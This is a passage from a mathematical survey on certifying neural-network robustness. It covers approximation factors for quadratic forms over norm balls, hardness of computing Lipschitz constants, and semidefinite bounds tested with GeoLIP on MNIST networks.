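An approximation of the largest drop does not always give an approximation of the radius. Suppose a classifier has a single input and its score after a perturbation t is (t − 1)² + 0.1. The score starts at 1.1 and never falls below 0.1, so the true radius is infinite. A method that overestimates the largest drop by 20% would report 1.2 instead of 1. Because 1.2 exceeds the starting score, the method could certify only a finite radius. This cannot happen when the score has no linear term, because the drop grows with the square of the radius, so overestimating the drop by a factor of K underestimates the radius by a factor of only √K.

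Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, avoided the problem by allowing a larger perturbation to achieve the full drop. Given a quadratic classifier, an input and a radius ε, their polynomial-time algorithm, with high probability, either certifies that no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the class or finds one of size at most C·ε·√log n that does, where C is a fixed constant.

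The algorithm solves a relaxation with one vector ui of length at most ε for each input and a unit vector u0 that stands for the number 1 in the linear term. If the relaxed optimum is less than f(x), the input is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm splits each ui into a part along u0 and a remainder ui⊥, and sets

δi = ⟨ui, u0⟩ + ⟨ui⊥, ζ⟩

for a standard Gaussian vector ζ. The average of δi is ⟨ui, u0⟩ and the average of δi·δj is ⟨ui, uj⟩, so the average drop equals the relaxed optimum, linear term included. A quadratic polynomial in Gaussians reaches its own average with at least some fixed probability, however many variables it has. The entries of δ are also very likely to stay below a multiple of ε·√log n. A few draws are therefore enough to find a perturbation that reaches the relaxed optimum, and such a perturbation brings the score to zero or below.

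If we raise ε until the relaxation stops certifying, the certified radius is at least 1/(C·√log n) of the true radius. This guarantee is stronger in one respect than those for two-layer networks, which compare the certified radius only with the radius that the formal constant would give. The loss also grows slowly with the number of inputs. Going from 784 to 150,528 multiplies √log n by 1.34, whereas the loss from converting an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound can grow by a factor of 13.9. Even without a linear term, improving √log n to a smaller factor γ would give an algorithm with approximation factor γ² for maximizing quadratic forms over sign vectors, a problem for which nobody has improved on log n.

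Awasthi and colleagues also used the algorithm to train robust classifiers. If some quadratic classifier labels all the data correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, their method finds a quadratic classifier with small error under perturbations smaller by a factor of order √log n. The score at any fixed point is linear in the unknown coefficients A, b and c, so each perturbed training point gives a linear constraint. There are infinitely many constraints, but the ellipsoid method needs only a procedure that finds a violated one, and the attack algorithm does this. For linear classifiers the attack is exact, so the √log n factor disappears.

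Learning can be easy even when certification is hard, because a learner could choose a different classifier that is easy to certify. Awasthi and colleagues therefore constructed about n² training points that force any robust quadratic classifier to be close to a given one. They showed that if maximizing a quadratic form over signs is hard to approximate within a factor η, and NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms, then no efficient learner can keep the loss in the radius below order √η. They also showed that learning with no loss in the radius is hard even if the learner may misclassify any fixed share of the data below a quarter.

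### Quadratic forms over the other ℓr balls

For r from 2 up to any finite value, the Gaussian rounding gives a constant factor. The relaxation maximizes Σ Mij·⟨ui, uj⟩ subject to Σ‖ui‖^r ≤ 1, which is a convex problem when r ≥ 2. Set xi = ⟨g, ui⟩ as before. The average of |xi|^r is γr^r·‖ui‖^r, so the average of ‖x‖r^r is at most γr^r. Since r ≥ 2, the average of ‖x‖r² is then at most γr². The form at x is at most ‖x‖r² times its maximum over the ball, so

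relaxed optimum ≤ γr²·(maximum).

Kindler, Naor and Schechtman obtained this result in 2008, along with a matching hardness result under the Unique Games Conjecture. Guruswami and colleagues later derived the hardness result from a weaker assumption. For r = 2 the factor is 1, because the maximum is the largest eigenvalue of M (or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative). For large r it grows roughly like r/e. Once r exceeds log n, the ℓr ball is within a constant factor of a cube, and the logarithmic bound applies instead.

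For r strictly between 1 and 2, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to approximate the maximum of ⟨x, Mx⟩ over the ℓr ball within a constant factor. If M = BBᵀ, then ⟨x, Mx⟩ is the squared Euclidean length of Bᵀx, so its maximum is the square of the r→2 norm of Bᵀ. By duality, this equals the square of the 2→r* norm of B. Since r* is greater than 2, the hardness of approximating this norm depends on the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved in the 2022 work that supplied the earlier table of type-2 constants that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor unless P = NP, even if every diagonal entry of M is zero.

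At r = 1, how well the form can be approximated depends on the diagonal of M. For matrices with a zero diagonal, Alon reportedly found a constant-factor algorithm in 2006, and a simple argument gives a factor of 2. Let a be the largest absolute value of any entry of M. Since the diagonal is zero, the form is at most a·Σ|xi||xj| over pairs i ≠ j, which is at most a when ‖x‖1 ≤ 1. Putting weight ½ on the two coordinates of the largest entry, with suitable signs, gives a/2. With a general diagonal, negative diagonal entries can lower the form's value at such concentrated vectors, and a constant factor again becomes unlikely.

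| r | Factor for quadratic forms | Factor for the formal constant of a two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 if the diagonal is zero; otherwise probably no constant | exact |
| between 1 and 2 | probably no constant | no constant, if P ≠ NP |
| 2 | exact | 1.253 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.465 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.648 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 1.729 |
| ∞ | at most 2·ln n + 2, and no constant | 1.780 |

The factors in the middle column apply to the drop. Without a linear term, the factor for the radius is the square root of the factor for the drop, which is 1.79 at r = 8. With a linear term, the rounding of Awasthi and colleagues also loses only a constant factor in the radius for each finite r ≥ 2, though the constant is larger.

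### The covariance body of a norm

All these upper bounds compare a quadratic form with the mean squared norm of a Gaussian vector. Bhattiprolu and colleagues turned this comparison into a method for arbitrary norms. Let X be a norm on vectors with n entries, and let Q be the largest value of ⟨x, Mx⟩ over ‖x‖X ≤ 1. The usual relaxation constrains the length of one vector per coordinate, which makes sense only if flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves the norm unchanged. Many norms, including most norms on matrices, lack this property.

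Their replacement is the upper covariance body U(X). A positive semidefinite matrix W belongs to it if a Gaussian vector G with mean zero and covariance W satisfies

E‖G‖X² ≤ 1.

Maximizing Σ Mij·Wij over W in U(X) gives exactly Q, the maximum of the form over the ball. Since Wij is the average of Gi·Gj, the sum is the average of ⟨G, MG⟩, which is at most Q·E‖G‖X² ≤ Q. The sum reaches Q when W has entries xi·xj, where x maximizes the form over the ball. The Gaussian vector with this covariance is x times a single standard Gaussian number, so its mean squared norm is ‖x‖X² ≤ 1 and W is in U(X). The sum for this W is ⟨x, Mx⟩ = Q.

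The new problem has a linear objective, but U(X) may not be convex. The type-2 constant limits how far it is from being convex. Take matrices W1, …, Wk in U(X) and non-negative weights s1, …, sk that add up to 1. If G1, …, Gk are independent Gaussian vectors with these covariances, then √s1·G1 + … + √sk·Gk is a Gaussian vector whose covariance is the weighted average Σ sj·Wj. Each Gj has the same distribution as −Gj, so we can insert random signs without changing anything. The definition of type 2 then gives

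E‖Σ √sj·Gj‖X² ≤ T2(X)²·Σ sj·E‖Gj‖X² ≤ T2(X)².

Dividing the average matrix by T2(X)² therefore puts it back into U(X), so the maximum over the convex hull of U(X) lies between Q and T2(X)²·Q. For ℓ∞, the factor T2(X)² is again of order log n.

The proof does not provide an algorithm, because the ellipsoid method also needs a separation oracle. Given a matrix W, this procedure either confirms that W lies in a slightly enlarged copy of U(X) or returns a hyperplane that separates W from U(X). For ℓr with 2 ≤ r < ∞, we can replace E‖G‖r² by the squared ℓr norm of the standard deviations √Wii, which is convex in W, easy to compute, and within a factor of γr² of the original. The procedure then amounts to the relaxation of Kindler and colleagues. For other norms, the main difficulty is finding such a substitute.

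### Norms whose type-2 constant grows quickly

A small type-2 constant is nearly necessary. Bhattiprolu and colleagues consider a sequence of efficiently computable norms, one for each dimension n, whose type-2 constants grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates quadratic forms over the unit balls of these norms within any constant factor, assuming the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis and NP ⊄ P/poly. The second assumption means that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in NP, even with a different circuit for each input length.

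The proof starts from the hardness of quadratic forms over ℓp balls with 1 < p < 2. By a 1983 theorem of Pisier, a space whose norm has a large type-2 constant contains a subspace on which the norm is almost proportional to an ℓp norm with p in this range. If the type-2 constant grows like a power of n, so does the dimension of the subspace. The reduction places a hard ℓp problem in the subspace and subtracts a large penalty for leaving it, so an algorithm for the original norm would also solve the ℓp problem.

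Constructing the subspace requires a list of vectors whose random sums are unusually long. Such a list always exists, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently from the norm alone. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about circuits, because a circuit can have the list built in. If an efficient algorithm can produce the list, it is enough to assume that NP has no efficient randomized algorithms.

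Under stronger assumptions about the difficulty of small set expansion, the same method rules out constant-factor approximation for norms whose type-2 constants grow more slowly than any power of n, such as 2^((log n)^c) for a constant c between 0 and 1. The method does not work for growth as slow as √log n, the rate for ℓ∞, whose hardness is proved separately.

### Why bounded type 2 is not sufficient

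Bhattiprolu and colleagues showed that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries to approximate even the simplest quadratic form, ‖x‖2², if it can learn about the norm only through membership queries, which ask whether a given point lies in the unit ball. This holds even when the type-2 constant is bounded.

The norm's unit ball is a Euclidean ball with two long spikes in opposite, randomly chosen directions. Let g be a standard Gaussian vector in ℝⁿ, choose a number a between 0 and ½, and set s = g/n^(1/2−a). The length of g is close to √n, so the length of s is close to n^a. The norm's unit ball is the convex hull of the Euclidean unit ball and the points s and −s. The largest value of ‖x‖2² over this hull is about n^(2a), compared with 1 for the Euclidean ball.

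The spike has little effect on the type-2 constant, which stays bounded as the dimension grows. Any vector of norm 1 is a weighted average of s or −s and a point in the Euclidean ball. In a random sum, the Euclidean parts add up as they do in Euclidean space, and so do the remaining parts, because they are all multiples of s and lie on one line.

But queries almost never reveal the spike. A point v outside the Euclidean ball can belong to the new ball only if |⟨v, g⟩|/‖v‖2 exceeds n^(1/2−a). If v is chosen without knowledge of g, then ⟨v, g⟩/‖v‖2 is a standard Gaussian. With n = 10,000 and a = ¼, the spike has length about 10 and the maximum is about 100, but each query detects the spike with probability less than 2 × 10⁻²³. As long as every answer agrees with the Euclidean ball, the algorithm gets no information about the spike's direction. Taking a close to ½ rules out any factor of the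 form n^(1−c) with c > 0 unless the number of queries is exponential in a power of n.

Brieden and colleagues used the same construction in 2001 for the problem of estimating a convex body's diameter, and the new part here is the bound on type 2. The result depends on restricted access to the norm, because an algorithm that could read the definition of the ball could find s there and return the answer immediately. The result matters for certification only if the set of allowed perturbations is available as a black box, such as a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes.

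Type 2 plays a similar role in statistics. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (Neykov, 2025) studies how to estimate an unknown vector from a noisy observation when the vector is known to lie in a convex body. If the type-2 constant is small and quadratic forms over the body can be approximated efficiently, its polynomial-time method comes within a power of log n of the best possible error. The paper also gives evidence, based on a conjecture about recovering a hidden submatrix, that an efficient way to compute the norm is not enough for this in arbitrary convex bodies.

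### Symmetric norms and norms on matrices

For symmetric norms, which do not change when we permute the coordinates or flip their signs, type 2 almost decides the question. Bhattiprolu and colleagues built an approximate separation oracle for every such norm, using only the ability to compute it. Quadratic forms over the unit ball then have a polynomial-time approximation within a factor of order

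T2⁶·(log T2)⁴ for large T2,

and within a constant if T2 is bounded. If T2 grows like a power of n, the hardness theorem excludes a constant. Norms with intermediate growth, such as ℓ∞, need separate treatment.

Some of these norms describe an attacker whose perturbation must stay within both an ℓp budget and an ℓq budget. The unit ball is then the intersection of two balls, and the norm is the larger of the two suitably scaled norms. The square of the larger norm is at most the sum of the two squares, so the squared type-2 constant of the combined norm is at most the sum of the two squared constants. The combined norm's constant therefore stays bounded as the dimension grows whenever p and q are both finite and at least 2, whatever the relative size of the budgets.

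This changes if the attacker has an ℓ1 budget, so that it can change each input by at most 1 and all inputs together by at most k. This is a smooth version of changing k inputs. If we divide the n inputs into n/k blocks of size k and let each vector be 1 on one block and 0 elsewhere, then each vector has norm 1 and every signed sum of them has norm n/k. The type-2 constant is therefore at least (n/k)/√(n/k) = √(n/k), so a constant-factor approximation is unlikely if k is much smaller than n. Quadratic forms over this ball include the problem of finding the densest group of k vertices in a graph, which researchers also believe is hard to approximate.

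Bhattiprolu and colleagues also list the sum of the k largest absolute entries, for fixed k, as a norm with a bounded type-2 constant. This cannot be right, because the norm is within a factor of k of ℓ∞, so its type-2 constant grows like √log n. The dual norms do have bounded cotype-2 constants, so the bilinear problem still has a constant-factor approximation.

For matrix perturbations, the natural counterparts of symmetric norms are the unitarily invariant norms, each of which applies a symmetric norm to the singular values. Garling and Tomczak-Jaegermann proved in 1983 that the matrix norm has a bounded type-2 constant exactly when the underlying symmetric norm does. In that case the framework again gives a constant-factor approximation, though the proven dependence on T2 is worse, of order T2⁸·(log T2)⁶. The results for the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, follow the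 same pattern as those for ℓ∞. The bilinear problem has a constant-factor approximation by a noncommutative version of Grothendieck's inequality, while the known algorithm for quadratic forms loses a factor of order log n.

We can also build new tractable norms from known ones. If two norms have bounded type-2 constants and constant-factor algorithms for quadratic forms, so do the norms that result from these operations:

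| Operation | The attacker it describes |
|---|---|
| Intersection of the balls | must respect both budgets |
| Minkowski sum of the balls | adds a perturbation from one ball to a perturbation from the other |
| Restriction to a subspace | can use only certain patterns of change |
| Quotient | acts through a linear map that merges some directions |
| Complex interpolation | has a budget in a norm between the two given norms |

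The new algorithm uses the old ones as black-box subroutines. A separation oracle for the upper covariance body of a Minkowski sum is hard to describe directly, even for ℓ4 and ℓ5. Bhattiprolu and colleagues instead work with Gaussian vectors whose mean squared dual norm is at least 1, because the dual norm of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two dual norms. For bilinear problems, which require the dual to have a bounded cotype-2 constant, they proved the corresponding result only for quotients and Minkowski sums.

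These theorems show that a constant exists, but not that it is small. The bounds for general symmetric and matrix norms contain unspecified constants and high powers of T2, so they do not yet guarantee a useful fraction of the radius for any particular classifier. The explicit factors γr² for ℓr balls, which come from relaxations designed for those norms, are much better.

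## Do the guarantees hold for deeper networks and for the true Lipschitz constant?

The constant-factor guarantees for two-layer networks are relative to the formal Lipschitz constant, which can be far above the true one. Suppose a network has two hidden units with the same input weights w and the same bias, and output weights +1 and −1. The units cancel at every input, so the network computes zero and its true constant is 0. The formal constant is ‖w‖r*, because its definition allows one unit to be on while the other is off. The semidefinite bounds are never below the formal constant, so they overestimate the true constant by at least as much.

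A large gap does not require identical units. With a single input and an odd number n of hidden units, let

f(x) = σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + 2σ(x − 2) − … + 2σ(x − n + 1),

where σ is the ReLU function. This is a sawtooth with slope 1 or −1 everywhere to the right of zero, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant switches on only the units with positive output weights, and those weights add up to n. With 257 hidden units, the certified radius is less than 0.4% of what the true constant would certify. A local bound fares much better here. At x = 100.5 the nearest corners are 0.5 away, so every slope is fixed in any smaller ball and the local formal constant is exactly 1.

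If no two of the n hidden units in a two-layer network switch at the same hyperplane, the formal constant is at most 2n times the true one. When x crosses unit i's hyperplane, the gradient changes by ui·wi, so its norm on one side is at least ‖ui·wi‖r*/2. Each ‖ui·wi‖r* is therefore at most twice the true constant, and the formal constant is at most the sum of these n norms.

### Convex networks

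The two constants are equal if every weight after the first layer is non-negative, which makes the network a convex function of its input. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove this equality for ℓ2 perturbations and one hidden layer without biases, and a short argument covers every norm and depth. Let g be the gradient for the slopes that attain the formal constant, and let δ be a perturbation of size 1 with ⟨g, δ⟩ = ‖g‖r*. Suppose first that the network has no biases. A ReLU unit that receives z outputs at least yz for any slope y between 0 and 1. Non-negative weights preserve this inequality from layer to layer, so f(δ) ≥ ⟨g, δ⟩. Since f(0) = 0, the output rises by at least the formal constant over a distance of 1. With biases, the same rate holds in the limit for large multiples of δ, because the biases become negligible.

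For two-layer networks with non-negative output weights, the guarantees of 56% for ℓ∞ and 79.8% for ℓ2 are therefore relative to the radius that the true global constant would certify. The hardness results also apply to the true constant. A network with the matrix [A, −A], no biases and output weights of 1 computes the sum of |⟨ai, x⟩| over the columns ai of A, and its true constant is ‖A‖∞→r*. So for r strictly between 1 and 2, it is NP-hard to approximate the true constant of a two-layer network within any constant factor.

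Better approximations are possible when there are few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla, describes a randomized algorithm by Shenmaier that approximates the formal constant of a two-layer network to within a relative error ε, for any norm. Its running time grows like (1 + 2/ε)^m, where m is the number of inputs. For an error of 10%, this expression equals 9,261 with three inputs and about 1.7 × 10¹³ with ten.

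Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the running time needed for accuracy must depend on m in this way, even for convex networks and ℓ2 perturbations. No deterministic algorithm can run in time g(m) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε, for any function g, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. FPT contains the problems solvable in time g(m) times a polynomial in the input size, and most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not among them.

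Exact computation remains feasible for some convex networks of any depth. For ℓ1 perturbations, Froese and colleagues compute the true Lipschitz constant by solving 2m linear programs, one for each sign of each of the gradient's m coordinates. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they need 2^m linear programs, one for each pattern of signs across the coordinates.

### Output weights of both signs

Classifiers usually have output weights of both signs. For such networks, Froese and colleagues prove that computing the true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, for any perturbation norm.

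Their proof turns a graph problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input for each colour, and certain values of that input represent the vertices of that colour. Three ReLU units produce a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 at one of these values and falls back to 0. Other spikes depend on the sum of two inputs and mark the pairs joined by an edge. The vertex values are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, so each edge spike identifies its pair.

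At most one spike per colour and one per pair of colours can be active at once, so at most T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spikes are active together. All T can be active only if the graph contains the group of vertices. An extra input shifts all the others at once, and the output's slope along it is 8T² when all T spikes are rising. If the group does not exist, at least one of the T spikes is always inactive, and the dual norm of the gradient is at most 8T² − 8.

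For k = 10, the two values are 24,200 and at most 24,192. The gap is too small to rule out good approximations, so this reduction proves only that exact computation is hard. The formal constant of the same network is usually much larger than either value, because the spikes for every vertex and edge all contribute to it at once.

### Two hidden layers

A second hidden layer makes the true constant much harder to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations within a factor of m^(1−c), for any c > 0. Their theorem is about the constant over a region of inputs, but the proof takes this region to be the whole space.

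The hardness proofs start from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is the largest group of vertices with no edges between them. The network has one input per vertex, and its first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex. Unit i is on only if xi is close to 1 or above and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1 or below. Units for neighbouring vertices can never be on together, so the units that are on always correspond to an independent set. With output weights of 1/(di + 1), where di is the number of neighbours of vertex i, each unit that is on adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. These contributions do not cancel, so the true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest independent set. For ℓ1 perturbations, an additional input feeds every unit of the second layer, and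 the slope along that input equals the number of units that are on.

Jordan and Dimakis say that the factor is almost linear in the network's encoding size, but the reduction supports this only for the number of inputs, because a dense graph with m vertices has about m²/2 edges and each edge needs its own weights. Froese and colleagues describe the result as NP-hardness, because approximating independent sets this well is NP-hard. The result would therefore still hold if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false.

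This does not conflict with a good approximation of the formal constant, which hardly depends on the graph in the two extreme cases:

| Graph with 784 vertices | True ℓ∞ constant | Formal ℓ∞ constant |
|---|---|---|
| no edges | 784 | 784 |
| every pair joined | 1 | 782 |

For the complete graph, only one unit in the second layer can be on at a time, but the formal constant is computed as if all 784 were on. An algorithm could approximate both formal constants within 1% without revealing anything about the largest independent set.

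Froese and colleagues report an even stronger result for two hidden layers: approximating the true constant within any factor, even one that grows with the network, is NP-hard for every norm. Subtracting T − 1 from the sum of spikes in the previous reduction gives a function that reaches 1 if the graph contains the required group of vertices and is never positive otherwise. Passing this function through one more ReLU unit gives a network that is zero everywhere exactly when the group does not exist. Its true constant is then 0, so any method with a finite approximation factor must return 0 when the group does not exist and a positive number when it does.

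The NP-hardness follows from an earlier paper by Froese, Grillo and Skutella. The newer paper also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Its abstract states W[2]-hardness for networks with two hidden layers, but the corollary in the text proves only W[1]-hardness.

A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a network with one hidden layer computes zero, so cancelling units like those in the first example are easy to find. With two hidden layers, this check is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can convert every such network into an equivalent one whose formal constant is within a fixed factor of the true one.

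For a fixed number of layers and very few inputs, the true Lipschitz constant can still be computed by listing the regions on which the network is linear. A network with m inputs and h hidden layers of n units each has on the order of n^(hm) such regions. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard even with one input, because the early layers can extract the digits of that number and the later layers can use them as separate inputs.

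### The semidefinite bound in deeper networks

The formal constant is also harder to bound when there are more layers. With two hidden layers, the gradient is

W1ᵀ·diag(y)·W2ᵀ·diag(z)·uᵀ,

where y and z hold the slopes of the two layers. Its ℓ1 norm is the largest value, over signs s, of a sum whose terms contain the product sj·yi·zk. Grothendieck's inequality covers sums in which each term is a product of two unknowns, because an inner product takes two vectors. With h hidden layers, each term has h + 1 unknowns.

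For r = 1, the inequality still applies directly to two hidden layers. Each entry of the gradient is a sum of terms in yi·zk, so we can bound the entries separately and keep the largest bound. Adding a row and column to each matrix, as in the two-layer reduction, gives a factor of K_G. The exact formula for one hidden layer no longer applies, since maximizing such a sum is NP-hard.

Wang and colleagues also extend their semidefinite programs to deeper networks. Every such program gives a valid upper bound, but that alone does not limit how much the bound overestimates. For ℓ∞ perturbations, applying Grothendieck's inequality once per hidden layer gives such a limit.

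The bound R is defined first for networks whose units compute absolute values, which have slopes between −1 and 1. The change in each input becomes a vector of length at most 1, and the change in each hidden unit's output becomes a vector no longer than the weighted sum of the vectors that unit receives. R is the largest possible value of Σ|ui|·‖vi‖, where vi is the vector for unit i of the last hidden layer. The ordinary formal problem is the case where all the vectors are one-dimensional, so R is a sound bound. When the problem is written in terms of the vectors' inner products, its constraints are linear and its objective is concave, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

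We can bound the overestimate by fixing the lengths of the vectors in the layer before last and optimizing only over their directions. This optimization is the relaxation of an ∞→1 norm, so some choice of signs gives a value of at least R/K_G. These signs fix the slopes of the last layer, which we can then merge into the output weights. The remaining network has one fewer hidden layer and a relaxed value of at least R/K_G. Repeating the step through all h layers produces an actual choice of slopes whose gradient has ℓ1 norm at least R/K_G^h.

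ReLU slopes run from 0 to 1. Allowing them to range from −1 to 1 raises the formal constant by at most a factor of 2 per layer, because each wider slope is a difference of two ReLU slopes. The extra sign from the two-layer reduction removes this loss in the last hidden layer. The overall factor is therefore at most 2^(h−1)·K_G^h:

| Hidden layers | Factor for absolute-value units | Factor for ReLU units | Share of the formal radius guaranteed for ReLU |
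|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 56% |
| 2 | 3.17 | 6.34 | 16% |
| 3 | 5.64 | 22.6 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 80.3 | 1.2% |

These factors do not depend on the number of inputs or the width of the layers. The product of the layer constants has no such guarantee, even with one hidden layer. If W is an n × n matrix of ±1 entries with perpendicular rows and every output weight is 1, the product is n², while the formal ℓ∞ constant is at most n^1.5.

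For ℓ2 perturbations, only the input step changes, with a factor of √(π/2) instead of K_G. The same argument bounds the error of the deeper version of LipSDP-Neuron, because its inequality qi(pi − qi) ≥ 0, applied to vectors, implies that ‖qi‖ ≤ ‖pi‖.

The loss in R can compound with depth. An example is a network with one input and absolute-value units. Two units receive the input x, and two more receive the sum and the difference of their outputs. Adding the last two outputs gives 2|x|, so the true constant is 2, which is also the formal constant. The relaxation gives 2√2, by the same calculation as for the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A chain of four such blocks, each feeding its result into the next, has eight hidden layers and a formal constant of 16, but R is 64. The table's factors are only upper limits on the loss, but for this relaxation some exponential growth with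 depth is unavoidable.

### Polynomial optimization

Latorre and colleagues take a different approach to deeper networks. They treat the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial p over a cube, after rescaling all the unknowns to run from 0 to 1. A bound p ≤ λ follows if we can write λ − p as a sum, with non-negative weights, of products of factors yi and 1 − yi. Each of these products is non-negative on the cube. For example,

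1 − (y1 + y2 − y1·y2) = (1 − y1)(1 − y2)

proves that y1 + y2 − y1·y2 never exceeds 1. If we allow products of at most k factors, finding the smallest λ is a linear program. Raising k gives a hierarchy of bounds, all valid, that can only improve.

The amount of computation rises quickly. With 100 unknowns, there are about 1.4 million products of at most three factors and 70 million of at most four. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by using the network's sparse connections. Each term of the polynomial contains only units that lie on a common path from input to output, so many combinations of units can be left out. This helps most with convolutional and pruned networks.

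The sum-of-squares hierarchy uses semidefinite programs instead. At level k, its matrix has a row for every product of at most k unknowns. The two-layer relaxations are at level 1. A cubic polynomial needs level 2 unless we add unknowns for the intermediate layers, as the relaxation R does. For 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, the matrix at level 2 has about 840,000 rows, compared with 1,041 at level 1 for a single hidden layer. The hierarchy is exact once the level equals the number of unknowns, but the matrix is then exponentially large. Any fixed level takes polynomial time, so the earlier hardness results apply to it.

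Higher levels of these hierarchies approach the formal constant, so they cannot remove the gap between it and the true constant. Closing that gap requires constraints that tie each slope to the input. If unit i receives zi and has slope yi, the conditions yi(1 − yi) = 0 and (2yi − 1)zi ≥ 0 force yi to be 1 when zi is positive and 0 when zi is negative.

Jordan and Dimakis impose the same link in LipMIP, a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each unit's state. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, it computes the true constant exactly over a bounded region if the boundaries where units switch are in general position. Almost all choices of weights meet this condition. It fails, for example, when x is written as 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), because both units switch at zero. Software that sets the slope of σ at zero to 0 then computes a gradient of 2 there, although the function has slope 1 everywhere.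 LipMIP can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

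## How accurate and how costly are the semidefinite bounds on trained networks?

The constant factors describe the worst possible network, and a trained one may be much easier to bound. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with GeoLIP, their implementation of the relaxations for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Every network classified more than 92% of the test images correctly. For each network, they bounded the Lipschitz constant of the class score for the digit 8.

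They compared GeoLIP with the product of the layer constants and with LiPopt, Latorre and colleagues' polynomial-optimization method. They also computed the gradient at 200,000 random inputs and kept the largest norm, which is a lower bound on the true constant. For 8 and 16 hidden units, they could find the exact formal constant by trying every pattern of slopes. The ℓ∞ results for two-layer networks were:

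| Hidden units | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product of layer constants | Largest sampled gradient | Exact formal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 | 134.76 | 134.76 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 | 175.24 | 175.24 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 | 253.89 | – |
| 128 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 | 266.22 | – |
| 256 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 | 306.98 | – |

With 16 units, GeoLIP's bound is 5.7% too high, LiPopt's is 48% too high, and the product is 3.3 times the exact value. With 256 units, the exact value is unknown but cannot exceed GeoLIP's bound, so LiPopt's bound is too high by a factor of at least 2.38 and the product by a factor of at least 6.3. The LiPopt figures are for degree 2. Degree 3 would give tighter bounds, but LiPopt's own projected running time was at least 200 hours for the network with 8 hidden units.

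### What the sampled gradients can show

For 256 hidden units, GeoLIP's bound is 1.38 times the largest sampled gradient. No sampled gradient can exceed the formal constant, so the relaxation overestimates that constant by at most 38% on this network, which is consistent with the limit of 1.783 that Wang and colleagues were checking. The actual error could be smaller, or even zero, because sampling may account for some or all of the gap. The 200,000 inputs can cover most of the 65,536 slope patterns for 16 units, but only a tiny fraction of the more than 10⁷⁷ patterns for 256 units. The rise in the ratio from 1.06 to 1.38 is therefore no evidence that the relaxation gets worse on wider networks.

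In the ℓ2 results for 256 units, sampling underestimated the formal constant. The bound is 18.590 and the largest sampled gradient is 14.610, a ratio of 1.272. The theorem guarantees that the bound is at most 1.253 times the formal constant, so the constant is at least 18.590/1.253 ≈ 14.83, larger than any sampled gradient. Where exhaustive search was possible, the ℓ2 bound was within 0.1% of the exact value.

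A better lower bound would come from rounding the relaxed solution to actual slopes, but the experiments do not include one.

Wang and colleagues took the small gaps as a sign that the true and formal constants are close on two-layer networks. We can expect them to be equal on these networks, which have 784 inputs and at most 256 hidden units. With fewer units than inputs, the units' weight vectors are almost always linearly independent. When they are, every set of values zi comes from some input, so every pattern of slopes occurs somewhere. Those inputs may look nothing like a digit, so the local constant around a real image can still be much smaller.

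An accurate bound does not make these networks robust. If the top score's lead over the runner-up had the same constant as the score for the digit 8 in the largest network, certifying against a change of 0.1 in every pixel would require a lead of 42.5. Even a perfect bound would require at least 30.7. Wang and colleagues trained the networks only for accuracy and did not try to keep the constant small.

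### Converting the ℓ2 bound on the same networks

Multiplying the ℓ2 bound by √784 = 28 gives a valid bound for ℓ∞ perturbations. For 256 units this bound is 520.5, which is 22% above GeoLIP's direct ℓ∞ bound and about half of LiPopt's. Across the five network sizes, the converted bound is 22% to 33% larger than GeoLIP's direct one, far below the worst-case factor of 28. These comparisons assume that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are for the same trained networks.

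The loss is small because the gradients are spread over most of the image. If the 784 entries of a gradient were independent Gaussians, the loss from conversion would be about 25%. Wang and colleagues' remark that converting between norms has no practical use therefore looks too pessimistic for ordinary MNIST networks.

### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues also ran GeoLIP on deeper networks with 64 units in each hidden layer. LiPopt could not handle these, because its degree must be at least the number of layers.

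| Layers | GeoLIP | Product of layer constants | Largest sampled gradient | GeoLIP ÷ sampled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 529 | 9,024 | 312 | 1.7 | 121 s |
| 7 | 5,157 | 14.2 million | 1,169 | 4.4 | 284 s |
| 8 | 8,327 | 82.4 million | 1,131 | 7.4 | 330 s |

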